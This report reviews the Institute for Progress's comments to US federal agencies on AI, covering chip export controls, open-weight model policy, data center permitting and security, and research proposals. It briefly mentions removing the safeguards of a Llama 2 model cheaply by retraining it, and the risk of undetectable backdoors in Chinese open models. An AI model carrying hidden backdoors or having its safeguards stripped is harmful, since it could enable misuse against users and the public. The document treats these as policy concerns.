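# Institute for Progress comments to US federal agencies on AI

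## How federal agencies take comments, and the Commerce Department proceedings of 2024

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a non-partisan think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on innovation policy. Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp founded it in 2022, according to Wikipedia's *Institute for Progress*. Its stated aim is to find practical reforms that speed up scientific discovery, attract skilled people to the United States and make it easier to build things there. IFP's undated staff page, *Team*, lists five areas of work: the organization of science, high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. Tim Fist directs the emerging technology work, which includes AI.

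Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, was an early backer of the Institute for Progress (IFP), recommending $2,215,000 in funding over 18 months. EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* lists the Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried, Emergent Ventures and the brothers Patrick and John Collison as other early funders. The staff page lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation as supporters. IFP accepts no donations from corporations or foreign governments.

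Staff at the Institute for Progress (IFP) brief Congress, give agencies technical help and file written comments when an agency asks for the public's views. Some filings concern subjects other than AI, such as the comments IFP published in August 2026 on a proposed White House budget office rule about federal financial assistance. IFP judges its work by "counterfactual policy impact", meaning changes that would not have happened without it. This impact is hard to judge from a docket, the public file of an agency's notices and the comments it received, because a docket shows what IFP asked for and what the agency did next, but seldom why.

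### What an agency owes a commenter

An agency issues a request for information (RFI) before it decides anything. It may use, quote or ignore the answers, and it does not have to reply to them.

Commenters have a stronger position when an agency issues a proposed rule, which is a draft regulation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency ordinarily has to publish the draft, take comments, consider them and explain the final rule. The Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that the agency must also respond to significant comments, which are roughly those that would call for a change in the rule if they were correct. A court can strike down a final rule if the agency ignored such a comment.

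With an interim final rule, an agency issues the regulation first and takes comments afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, often issues rules this way. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress exempted most of the bureau's export-control work from the rulemaking requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and from the court review that enforces them. BIS still often invites comments and answers them, but a commenter whose argument it ignores has little legal recourse.

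The Commerce Department took comments in four large proceedings on AI and computing power in 2024. Searches found no IFP comment in any of them, though IFP may have filed one.

### The chip rule of October 2023

BIS issued its first broad controls on AI hardware in October 2022. Those controls still allowed some cutting-edge chips to be exported to China, as the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, pointed out in *Comment on the Revised 2023 AI Hardware Export Controls* (2024). On October 17, 2023, BIS revised the controls with a new system for determining which chips need an export license and added thirteen firms to a trade blacklist.

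This was an interim final rule, so companies and researchers were commenting on controls already in force. The software industry's trade association, SIIA, filed its *Comment of the Software & Information Industry Association to interim final rule* (2024) on January 17, and several research groups published comments in February.

One of the February comments is connected to IFP but is not an IFP filing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defense and security, hosts it under the title *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024). The comment attributes its views to its writers alone, not their employers. The web page does not name them, but they describe two October 2023 papers as their own earlier research: one by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, the other by Grunewald and Michael Aird. Fist now directs emerging technology policy at IFP.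 The comment is therefore useful as background to IFP's later work on chips, but it does not show IFP's position in early 2024.

The paper argued that BIS needed an explicit strategy because it was trying to block several quite different things at once. Training a leading general-purpose model at reasonable cost took thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips, and blocking this was fairly feasible. Specialized models for writing code, predicting protein sequences or steering robots needed only tens to hundreds, and developers could also train many of them on uncontrolled gaming hardware. The paper estimated that, if enforcement did not change, buyers linked to China might be able to smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year by 2025. On these figures, a year of smuggling could have supplied even the large training runs that BIS had the best chance of stopping.

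The CNAS comment recommended a chip registry combined with random inspections to find diverted chips, and new country groups that reflected the risk of diversion. BIS had also asked the public how to define a "data center" chip so as to separate it from consumer versions, a problem the comment described as partly intractable.

BIS had also asked about infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of computing power, storage and networking over the internet. A Chinese company that cannot buy a controlled chip might rent one in another country. In its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advised against restricting American firms that rent computing power to Chinese customers, arguing that the October 2023 rule already dealt with the most worrying case, Chinese cloud providers' own data centers outside China.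 (BIS took up remote access in an interim final rule of November 2026, as CNAS notes.) On another of the bureau's questions, *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) argued for technical solutions, including governance mechanisms on the chips themselves.

The controls stayed in force while BIS took these comments.

### NTIA and open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. In Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful open-weight models and report back to him. The department gave the job to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. In February 2024, NTIA published a request for comment, which was a type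 of RFI and did not propose a regulation. The agency received 332 comments and reported its findings in July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

The order covered "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control.

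Releasing such a model is hard to reverse. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can pass them on, whatever the developer later decides, and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. NTIA cited researchers who had done this to one of Meta's Llama 2 models for under $200. Users can also run the model on their own machines, which lets a hospital use it without sharing patient data with the developer but also prevents the developer from seeing misuse.

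NTIA centered its assessment on the "marginal risk" of open weights, meaning the risk they add to what people can already do with closed models and other existing technology. Many commenters had urged this approach, and the agency quotes seventeen of them in a single endnote, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the US Chamber of Commerce. The match between comments and report is unusually close here, and the agency cites the comments by name. But researchers had also published the idea separately, so even here it is difficult to say how much the comments influenced the agency.

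NTIA weighed three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or actively promoting openness. It chose monitoring, concluding that the evidence was too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule out ever needing them. A ban would have made it harder to gather the missing evidence, since outside researchers could no longer study the models. Promoting openness without monitoring the risks would have left the government unprepared if those risks grew. The agency admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

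Under its plan, officials would collect evidence on specific risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when the added risk substantially outweighed the added benefit. An appendix illustrates the procedure with a model that helps someone make a weapon. Officials would ask how much training the user still needs and how hard the materials are to get:

- Suppose a person with a specialized master's degree could do it with materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restriction. The government should then consider restricting either the model or the materials.
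- If the user needs a doctorate and the materials come only from heavily regulated suppliers, the table recommends doing nothing.

NTIA offered these thresholds as an example only and left the real ones to specialists.

Waiting for evidence of a danger may mean acting too late. NTIA acknowledged that proof might appear only after a developer had built or released a model that posed the danger. Once a capability is in an open model, it may be impossible to remove from circulation. The agency therefore treated the best closed models as an early warning. Testing them would give officials some time before open models caught up, a period NTIA called the "policymaking runway".

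Commenters disagreed about how far open models lagged behind closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI six months to a year. Stability AI, which develops open models, argued that the lag was shrinking, since an open model took about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta replied that no general estimate was possible. If the shorter estimates were right, the plan required the government to test a closed model, agree on the danger and put a restriction in place within a few months, though NTIA had just said the government could not act that fast.

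It was also hard to decide which models to monitor. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 8B fell below the executive order's size threshold, yet it beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. NTIA therefore advised officials to look also at training data, computing power, measured capabilities and the number of people using a model. If restrictions became necessary, they could range from a ban on releasing the weights, with public access only through hosted versions, to a ban on all distribution. The agency left open whether existing export-control law would allow such restrictions and noted that limits on publishing weights might face First Amendment challenges.

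None of the 286 endnotes cites IFP, but they quote only a fraction of the 332 comments, so this is weak evidence that IFP did not file one. IFP gave a view of open models in its March 2025 comment on the AI Action Plan.

### Customer checks for cloud providers, and reports on large models

The other two proceedings concerned proposed rules. BIS published the first on January 29, 2024, to stop foreign actors from using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The rule would have required American IaaS providers to verify their customers' identities and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. It would also have let the commerce secretary prohibit or set conditions on dealings with particular foreign customers or whole jurisdictions.

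The checks resemble the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. Each provider would keep a written identification program suited to its risks, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. Providers would also report foreign transactions in which a customer used American cloud services to train a dual-use model that might enable malicious cyber activity. BIS took comments for 90 days, until April 29, 2024.

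In September 2024 BIS proposed that companies building the largest models and computing clusters report to it every quarter. The law firm Akin Gump set out the thresholds in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. A developer would have to report a model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The owner of a cluster would have to report it if its machines were networked at 300 gigabits per second or faster and could perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster performing 10^20 operations per second continuously would reach the model threshold in about eleven and a half days. The notices would cover plans for the following six months, so the government would have learned of a very large training run before it began. BIS would then send each company further questions.

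BIS had finalized neither rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The cloud proposal rested on two orders, as the law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024). The older one, Executive Order 13984, was issued on January 19, 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term, and deals with malicious cyber activity. It remained in force, so the customer checks still had a legal basis, but the provisions on AI training lost the order that had called for them.

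The reporting proposal was more vulnerable to the revocation of Executive Order 14110. BIS had issued it principally under that order and the Defense Production Act, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. A president cannot revoke a statute, so BIS kept whatever power the act gave it to survey industry, but it no longer had an instruction to use that power on AI developers.

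No final rule or notice of withdrawal has been found for either proposal, so both may still be formally pending. An agency has to respond to comments only when it publishes a final rule, so BIS does not have to answer the comments on these proposals unless it publishes one.

NTIA had already delivered its report when Executive Order 14110, which was behind the work, was revoked, so the revocation did not undo the report. The chip rule did not depend on the order and stayed in place. On January 23, 2025, Trump signed a new order directing officials to review actions taken under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy. It also called for an AI Action Plan within 180 days, and the White House soon asked the public what the plan should include.

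## The March 2025 comment on the AI Action Plan: data centers, open models and research

On February 6, 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what the AI Action Plan should include. The Institute for Progress filed a 14-page comment on March 15, the deadline. Its six parts cover data centers, open models, research, government testing of AI models, immigration and export controls on chips.

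The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025, and President Trump signed three executive orders on AI the same day, including one on data centers. The law firm Davis Polk, in *America's AI Action Plan Pillar 2 Building American AI Infrastructure*, counted more than 100 policy actions in the plan, about 30 of them on infrastructure. The plan is not formally binding, as Latham & Watkins noted in *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights*, so its effect depends on what agencies do with it.

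The plan does not credit commenters. IFP had told the government that it could reuse the comment's text without attribution, so the lack of credit does not show that officials ignored the comment.

### Special Compute Zones

IFP wanted the federal government to choose "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts (GW). By a common industry estimate, one gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). At that rate, a 5 GW cluster would use as much power as about 3.75 million homes.

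A company can train a model far from the people who will use it, so it can build the data center wherever power is easiest to get. IFP suggested building on federal land, where local governments have less control, and at existing nuclear sites, retired coal plants and places suited to solar or geothermal power. Concentrating data centers in a few regions would mean fewer parties had to agree and would let projects share the cost of energy infrastructure.

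The proposal had five steps:

1. The government would appoint an "AI Infrastructure Czar" who knew both the executive branch and the energy industry.
2. Officials would pick the zones. They would look for old energy sites that the Energy Department's loan program could help upgrade, and for land that the government could acquire for new nuclear plants.
3. The government would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Title I of the act would move orders for scarce equipment, such as gas turbines and transformers, ahead of other customers' orders. Title III allows federal loans, which could carry security conditions.
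4. Agencies would shorten environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes agencies study the effects of projects they fund or approve. IFP pointed to special NEPA rules for emergencies and classified work, and to a national security exemption in the Endangered Species Act. It also wanted more "categorical exclusions", which let an agency skip detailed review for kinds of work that normally do little harm. Since 2023, agencies have been able to adopt one another's exclusions.
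5. Companies that took federal help would have to meet security requirements.

IFP justified the last step as a remedy for a market failure. AI companies are racing one another, so a company that spent enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers might fall behind rivals that did not. Each company therefore spends too little on security, even if its leaders take the danger seriously. The public would share the loss if a foreign government stole a powerful model or sabotaged a cluster. The government could make the spending worthwhile by offering permits and power in exchange for security.

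This would work only if the help were worth more than the security cost, because a company that found power elsewhere could refuse the terms and keep its lead. IFP did not estimate either amount. It proposed basing the initial security requirements on existing federal standards for defense contractors, cloud services and encryption, but acknowledged that these would not fully protect AI data centers against the most sophisticated attackers. Government experts would have to work out the remaining requirements with each builder by helping with design, staff screening and test break-ins.

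### Faster permits without the security terms

Trump adopted much of the permitting half of this proposal. The White House's *Executive Order 14318* (2025), which he signed the day the plan came out, gave agencies ten days to identify categorical exclusions that other agencies could adopt, the same mechanism IFP had recommended. The order also called for new exclusions and for a program of loans, grants and tax incentives. Federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost would presumably not trigger a NEPA review. The Interior, Energy and Defense Departments were to make land available.

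Trump's order applies to data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, whereas IFP's minimum was 5 gigawatts, and it is not limited to particular zones. It creates no infrastructure czar and does not invoke the Defense Production Act. It tells agencies to consult in advance on how ten years of common construction work would affect endangered species, instead of using the national security exemption. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality repealed its NEPA regulations in April 2025, including the special rules that IFP had cited.

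The July 2025 order sets no security duties for AI developers. It also revoked a January 2025 order by President Biden that had attached security requirements to AI data centers on federal land. The government therefore asked for less security in return for its land after July 2025 than when IFP filed its comment.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* promises streamlined permitting "while Guaranteeing Security". The measure behind this phrase would keep foreign adversaries' technology out of the infrastructure. That addresses part of IFP's concern about supply chains, but it does not require companies to protect their models from hackers or disloyal employees. Elsewhere, the White House told agencies to help developers protect their work, without making permits depend on that protection.

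The Department of Energy had begun looking for sites before the plan came out. In April 2025 it listed 16 of its own sites in its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* and asked companies for ideas. It hoped construction would begin by the end of the year and the data centers would start operating by the end of 2027. Searches found no IFP response to this request. In July the department chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

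A year later, progress was uneven:

- **Paducah:** The department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop a 1.8 GW campus, with new gas plants and batteries alongside it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and expects construction to finish in 2031.
- **Savannah River:** The department's nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data center. This was not a final award.
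- **Oak Ridge:** The department turned down the proposals it had received, at least for now. Ben Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (2026) that it was concentrating on Paducah and on Portsmouth, Ohio, where it had announced a similar project in March.

The Paducah announcement mentions no security conditions. Any agreement at Savannah River depends on "safety and security evaluations", which NNSA does not describe. The leases may contain terms that the department has not announced, so the order is stronger evidence than these projects are that the government left out IFP's security conditions.

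### A second attempt at the exchange

In November 2025, IFP proposed a similar exchange to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had asked FERC to consider rules for connecting "large loads", such as data centers, to the grid. FERC took comments on his advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an optional stage before a proposed rule.

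In its filing, the Institute for Progress (IFP) supported faster grid connections, especially for data centers that agree to use less power when supplies are tight. Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand each year, which leaves much of their capacity idle the rest of the time. IFP cited a Duke University estimate that the grid could take on 76 GW of new demand with little expansion if the new users cut their consumption by an average of 0.25% over the year. Under Wright's proposal, flexible users would get a faster connection study, which might take as little as 60 days, according to IFP's *Fast and Secure Grid Interconnection for American AI Leadership* (2026).

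IFP wanted to limit this faster route to data centers that met strict security standards. It warned that hackers might take over the software that manages a data center's workload and repeatedly start and stop a gigawatt-scale job, making demand on the grid swing. They might also trigger the protective systems that switch a data center to backup power when the voltage drops, which would suddenly cut its demand on the grid. A transmission fault accidentally caused a similar cut in July 2024, when about 1,500 megawatts of demand, mostly from data centers, dropped off the grid at once. That accident did not show how easily an attacker could do this on purpose.

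IFP asked FERC to do three things:

- create a registration category for operators of large data centers;
- have the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory reliability standards for the grid, draft physical and cybersecurity standards for them;
- make faster connection depend on meeting those standards.

The first two requests partly match a later FERC order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, issued on July 16, 2026. FERC ordered NERC to file standards for "computational loads" by December 31, 2026. It also told NERC to write rules for registering the companies responsible for those loads. FERC used the same section of the Federal Power Act that IFP had cited, but it relied on NERC's comments and did not mention IFP's. NERC had already started work on the standards in March. The order deals with grid reliability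 and does not mention cyberattacks or sabotage.

FERC did not adopt the third request in that order. It had addressed connection speed separately on June 18, when it told six regional grid operators to either show that their rules handled large loads adequately or propose changes. The National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) describes reforms to studies, cost sharing and transmission services, including services for flexible users.

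If NERC's standards eventually cover security and apply to every large data center, IFP's exchange may be less necessary. Complying would not put a company behind its American competitors, because they would have to comply too. But standards designed to protect the grid would not necessarily stop someone from stealing an AI model.

### Open models

IFP divided open models, which it called "open source", by what they can do. It thought that models with "highly offense-favored capabilities", in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, would need to be kept secure from adversaries, and that the government should support the others. IFP did not say how officials would tell the two groups apart, a problem NTIA had tried to address in 2024 with thresholds for added risk.

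IFP expected governments and operators of critical infrastructure to be attracted to open models for their privacy and control. It worried that they would choose Chinese models, which might contain propaganda or hidden backdoors that nobody could reliably detect. In the month before the comment, users downloaded Meta's open models about 30 million times from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and DeepSeek's about 15 million times. Downloads are a rough measure of popularity, since they don't show how much people use a model afterward.

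It is hard to help American open models without helping foreign ones. IFP pointed out that most users can switch models at little cost, and that foreign developers can use public datasets too. It proposed two forms of support that would favor American developers:

- **Prizes:** Federal agencies would reward Americans who built open models for science, or general-purpose models that were reliable, had low potential for misuse and came with proof that they contained no backdoors. An agency would pay only for success. The prize for general-purpose models would be difficult to award, because judges would first need the method for ruling out backdoors that IFP said did not exist.
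- **Free hosting:** The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a program that gives researchers access to computing power, would also run open models from American researchers, startups and small companies for free or at a reduced price. A small developer often cannot afford to keep servers running for a model that few people use.

In the Action Plan, the White House supported open models and a continued NAIRR, but it did not adopt IFP's proposals for prizes and free hosting. It left decisions about releasing a model to the developer, without IFP's exception for dangerous models. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science. This served one of IFP's goals, but with upfront funding instead of a prize.

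In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on December 3, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor scored 33%. Anyone can therefore already download a model with strong hacking abilities, and the US government cannot control whether a Chinese company releases the next one.

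### Research and a secure data center

IFP argued that companies were making AI more capable much faster than they were making it reliable or secure. It proposed four large federal research projects to reduce the gap.

The first was on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal processing produces its behavior. IFP wanted an effort as ambitious as the Human Genome Project, with prizes for new techniques. The government could also promise in advance to buy any technique that met a set specification.

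The second was hardware security. An attacker with physical access to a chip can tamper with it or pick up secrets from its electromagnetic emissions. Newer NVIDIA chips could protect data during processing across one rack of servers, but not yet across a whole cluster. IFP suggested a prize for tamper-resistant enclosures that did not slow the chips down much. It also suggested that the standards agency NIST review where existing hardware standards fell short.

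The third project was formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software does what its specification requires. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took five years. IFP expected AI to make such proofs much cheaper, and proposed training data and pilot projects for critical infrastructure, including methods for old systems that are hard to rebuild. People would still have to specify correctly what each old system should do, because a proof does not protect against mistakes in the specification.

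Finally, IFP wanted the Defense Department to build and run a pilot AI cluster at Security Level 4, the research organization RAND's term for security that can withstand routine attacks from the most capable state hackers. According to IFP, no data center for training AI had reached this level. Classified government data centers protect secrets, but they do not need the scale and speed of an AI cluster. The pilot would let the government test security measures at that scale and speed.

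The Action Plan comes closest to these requests on interpretability. It calls for a program led by the defense research agency DARPA to study interpretability, control and robustness, but gives no budget for it. The plan includes nothing similar to the proposed formal verification project or the prize for tamper-resistant enclosures.

The White House plan called for "high-security" data centers for the military and intelligence agencies, as the law firm Jones Day noted in *White House Releases Plan to Build US AI Infrastructure* (2025). Agencies were to write new technical standards for these facilities and use classified computing more. This overlaps with IFP's aim, but the plan doesn't mention Security Level 4 or a pilot cluster. Searches found no announcement that the Defense Department had built a pilot cluster by late 2026.

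### A national security mission for the AI Safety Institute

IFP wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government's AI testing body within NIST, but change its job. AISI already had technical staff, and NIST could hire flexibly and industry trusted it. But national security was not NIST's main purpose, and IFP expected AISI to drift toward writing general guidelines unless the White House gave it other work.

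Under the proposal, AISI would study American and foreign models, including unreleased ones, and forecast their implications for national security. It would report directly to senior national security officials and advise on technical questions, such as where to set limits in export controls.

The government adopted much of this mission. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to test for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In the Action Plan, the White House put CAISI in charge of working with developers to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models covered their performance, security flaws and political censorship.

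CAISI remained within NIST, without the direct reporting line that IFP had requested. The Commerce Department made it the industry's main point of contact with the government on AI testing. That role resembles OpenAI's proposal to turn AISI into a single "front door" to the government, which the online journal Just Security reported in its survey of the comments. Anthropic, like IFP, had asked the government to keep AISI and strengthen its work on national security.

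IFP asked for faster and clearer routes to visas and green cards for AI researchers and entrepreneurs. It suggested, for instance, adding AI jobs to the government's list of shortage occupations. The Action Plan has no proposals on skilled immigration. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers.

### How many others asked for the same things

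IFP later used AI to sort all 10,068 submissions to OSTP into a public database. About 93% came from individuals, and most of those were very short and concerned copyright. IFP identified 721 submissions from organizations as the most likely to contain substantive policy ideas, according to the Institute for Progress' *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Its analysis extracted 4,784 recommendations, which could each fall under several topics:

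| Topic | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 |
| Security | 721 |
| Talent and education | 662 |
| Evidence of risks | 605 |
| Basic science | 462 |
| Open-source AI | 156 |

Nearly a quarter of the recommendations concerned infrastructure. Common requests included leasing federal land for data centers, using the Defense Production Act to speed up permits and expanding categorical exclusions. Just Security reported that OpenAI and CNAS also proposed special zones for data centers. The White House would therefore have received most of IFP's permitting ideas without IFP's comment.

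Some of the security recommendations would have tied companies' access to federally subsidized energy to their security measures, much like the exchange IFP proposed. The database includes IFP's own comment, and IFP published totals for whole topics but not for individual proposals, so its analysis does not show how many other organizations wanted security conditions on government help.

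## Proposals on chip export controls, and what the Bureau of Industry and Security did

The last part of IFP's March 2025 comment addressed export controls on chips. IFP considered access to chips the largest American advantage over China in AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, had similarly said that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. IFP wanted to keep the controls but thought BIS's approach to them was costly.

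A ban on exports to China works poorly if Chinese buyers can get the same chips through Malaysia or Singapore, so BIS had extended its restrictions to more and more countries. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argued that these broad bans immediately reduce American companies' sales and do more damage over time, because customers turn to foreign suppliers, and manufacturers redesign their products to avoid American parts. The bans also do not stop a chip that has already been smuggled into China from working there. IFP did not estimate the lost sales.

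### Trading security features for market access

IFP proposed "conditional export controls", under which BIS would still tighten restrictions when it discovered large-scale smuggling or a new misuse, but would exempt chips with features that hinder either. A company that built a more secure chip could then sell it to more customers.

The comment's example was the Low Processing Performance (LPP) license exception. BIS had created it in January 2025 as part of the AI diffusion rule, an interim final rule that limited chip exports to most of the world. Under LPP, a company in most countries could import up to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), the bureau's measure of computing speed, each year without a license. The White House put this at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion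 as Biden Exits*. IFP gave the same figure, counted in NVIDIA H100s, a leading chip for training AI models.

The limit applied to each company, with no limit for a country as a whole. A smuggler could therefore set up 60 shell companies, order 1,700 H100s for each and obtain 102,000, about as many as the largest data centers then under construction would hold.

IFP asked BIS to lower the cap in suspected smuggling hubs. Companies there could still import up to 1,700 chips if those above the lower cap had a feature such as location verification, which checks that a chip is still in the country it was sold to. The comment did not specify the lower cap, but Tao Burga, a technology fellow at IFP, suggested 200 chips in a longer version of the proposal, *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, published on rebuilding.tech. The lower cap would apply to India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines,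 Singapore and Thailand, along with countries that already faced controls in October 2023.

At 200 chips each, a smuggler would need 510 shell companies to obtain the same 102,000 chips. The extra companies would add little to the total cost. Burga wrote that a shell company costs as little as a few thousand dollars, and the chips would be worth about $2.5 billion at his price of $25,000 each. The lower cap would help mainly because hundreds of new companies placing similar orders are easier to notice than sixty, provided BIS has the staff to look for them.

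Burga also drafted a rule under which BIS would certify each chip model once, instead of reviewing every shipment. The manufacturer would have to prove that the security features worked. Location verification would qualify 60 days after publication, and features that slow a chip down in the wrong country or for a prohibited use would qualify after ten months. BIS could revoke a certification if smugglers found a way around the feature.

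BIS had done something similar in 2016, when it exempted sensitive technical data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a set standard. Major cloud providers now advertise that they meet that standard. But companies already knew how to encrypt data in 2016, while some of the chip features IFP had in mind still needed years of research.

### How a chip can prove where it is

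Location verification measures how long a signal takes to travel. A server in a known place sends the chip a short message, and the chip returns a reply signed with its own secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away and cannot be in mainland China. Burga said the method is accurate to within tens to hundreds of miles, which is enough to identify a region without revealing what the chip is computing.

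A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed one up. To make a chip in China appear to be in Singapore, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key, use it to reply from a machine near the server, and repeat this for thousands of chips. Burga thought only a hostile government might manage it.

Disconnecting the chip is much easier. Burga answered that BIS would notice when chips stopped replying and could then concentrate on those. BIS would still have to find them, and an inspector who visits the original data center may learn only that they are gone.

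He would not have used any of these features to justify exports to China or Russia, because a determined government with physical access to a chip might defeat them. The exemptions were for allies and neutral countries.

### Chips for running models

IFP also wanted a new restriction with no exemption. NVIDIA had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with a processor slow enough to stay within the export rules, but the chip's memory was faster than the H100's.

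Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, matters a great deal for running a language model. The model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each piece, so the processor often finishes its calculations and waits for more data. In training, the chip handles many pieces of text together, so it does more calculation per read and the processor's speed matters more.

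A simplified example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model's parameters take up 70 gigabytes and the chip serves one user at a time. Dividing the bandwidth by 70 gigabytes gives the most pieces of text the chip could produce in a second:

| | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Maximum pieces of text per second |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese chip | 1.6 | 23 |
| IFP's proposed limit | 2.0 | 29 |
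| NVIDIA H100 | 3.35 | 48 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 4.0 | 57 |

By this calculation, which uses IFP's bandwidth figures, the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100. IFP reported the same advantage for running models.

IFP asked BIS to control any data-center chip whose built-in high-bandwidth memory could transfer more than 2 terabytes of data per second. It argued that chips for running models had become more important because newer models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, use far more computing power to work through a question before answering it. It added that developers also use existing models to generate training data for the next ones, so a chip that is poor at training can still contribute to it.

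This proposal is in some tension with IFP's case against blanket bans, since it would have closed a market to American companies and given Chinese buyers another reason to choose domestic chips. The proposed limit may have reduced that tension, because it was above the bandwidth of the best Chinese chip and NVIDIA could still have offered a chip with more bandwidth.

### Paying for enforcement

None of these controls would work without people to enforce them. IFP described BIS as short of money and staff and dependent on outdated technology. In one case, it noted, a single shipment of smuggled chips was worth almost twice the bureau's budget for export enforcement. It urged Congress to grant the additional $32 million that BIS had requested for fiscal year 2025, and suggested other ways to add capacity:

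- **Fees:** BIS could charge for some export license applications.
- **Whistleblower rewards:** BIS would put part of the fines it collects into a fund for people who report large smuggling operations. The Securities and Exchange Commission runs a similar fund for tips about financial fraud.
- **Private lawsuits:** Individuals could sue companies that break export rules and keep part of the penalty. The False Claims Act already allows such suits, called *qui tam* actions, against people who defraud the government.

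BIS needed authority from Congress to do each of these things. TechNet, a technology trade group, agreed with IFP about funding. Its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), sent five days after IFP filed, asked for a properly funded BIS and better monitoring of where chips go. The Commerce Department later testified to Congress on the BIS FY26 budget, under the subtitle "Export Controls and the AI Arms Race". Searches found no figure for the amount Congress finally approved.

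### Two reversals in 2025

In April 2025, less than a month after IFP filed its comment, the government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to sell China the H20 and other chips with comparable memory bandwidth. This was close to what IFP had recommended, but the timing does not show that IFP influenced the decision. The government notified NVIDIA directly instead of issuing a public rule, so there is no docket explaining its reasons.

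The restriction lasted only until the summer, when President Trump allowed H20 sales again. A Hoover Institution commentary called that decision misguided.

In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, to which companies had objected strongly. In its comment of April 15, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the rule "flawed" and said its complexity and reach would harm American chipmakers' long-term competitiveness, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). In *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025), the association argues that individual provisions were impractical.

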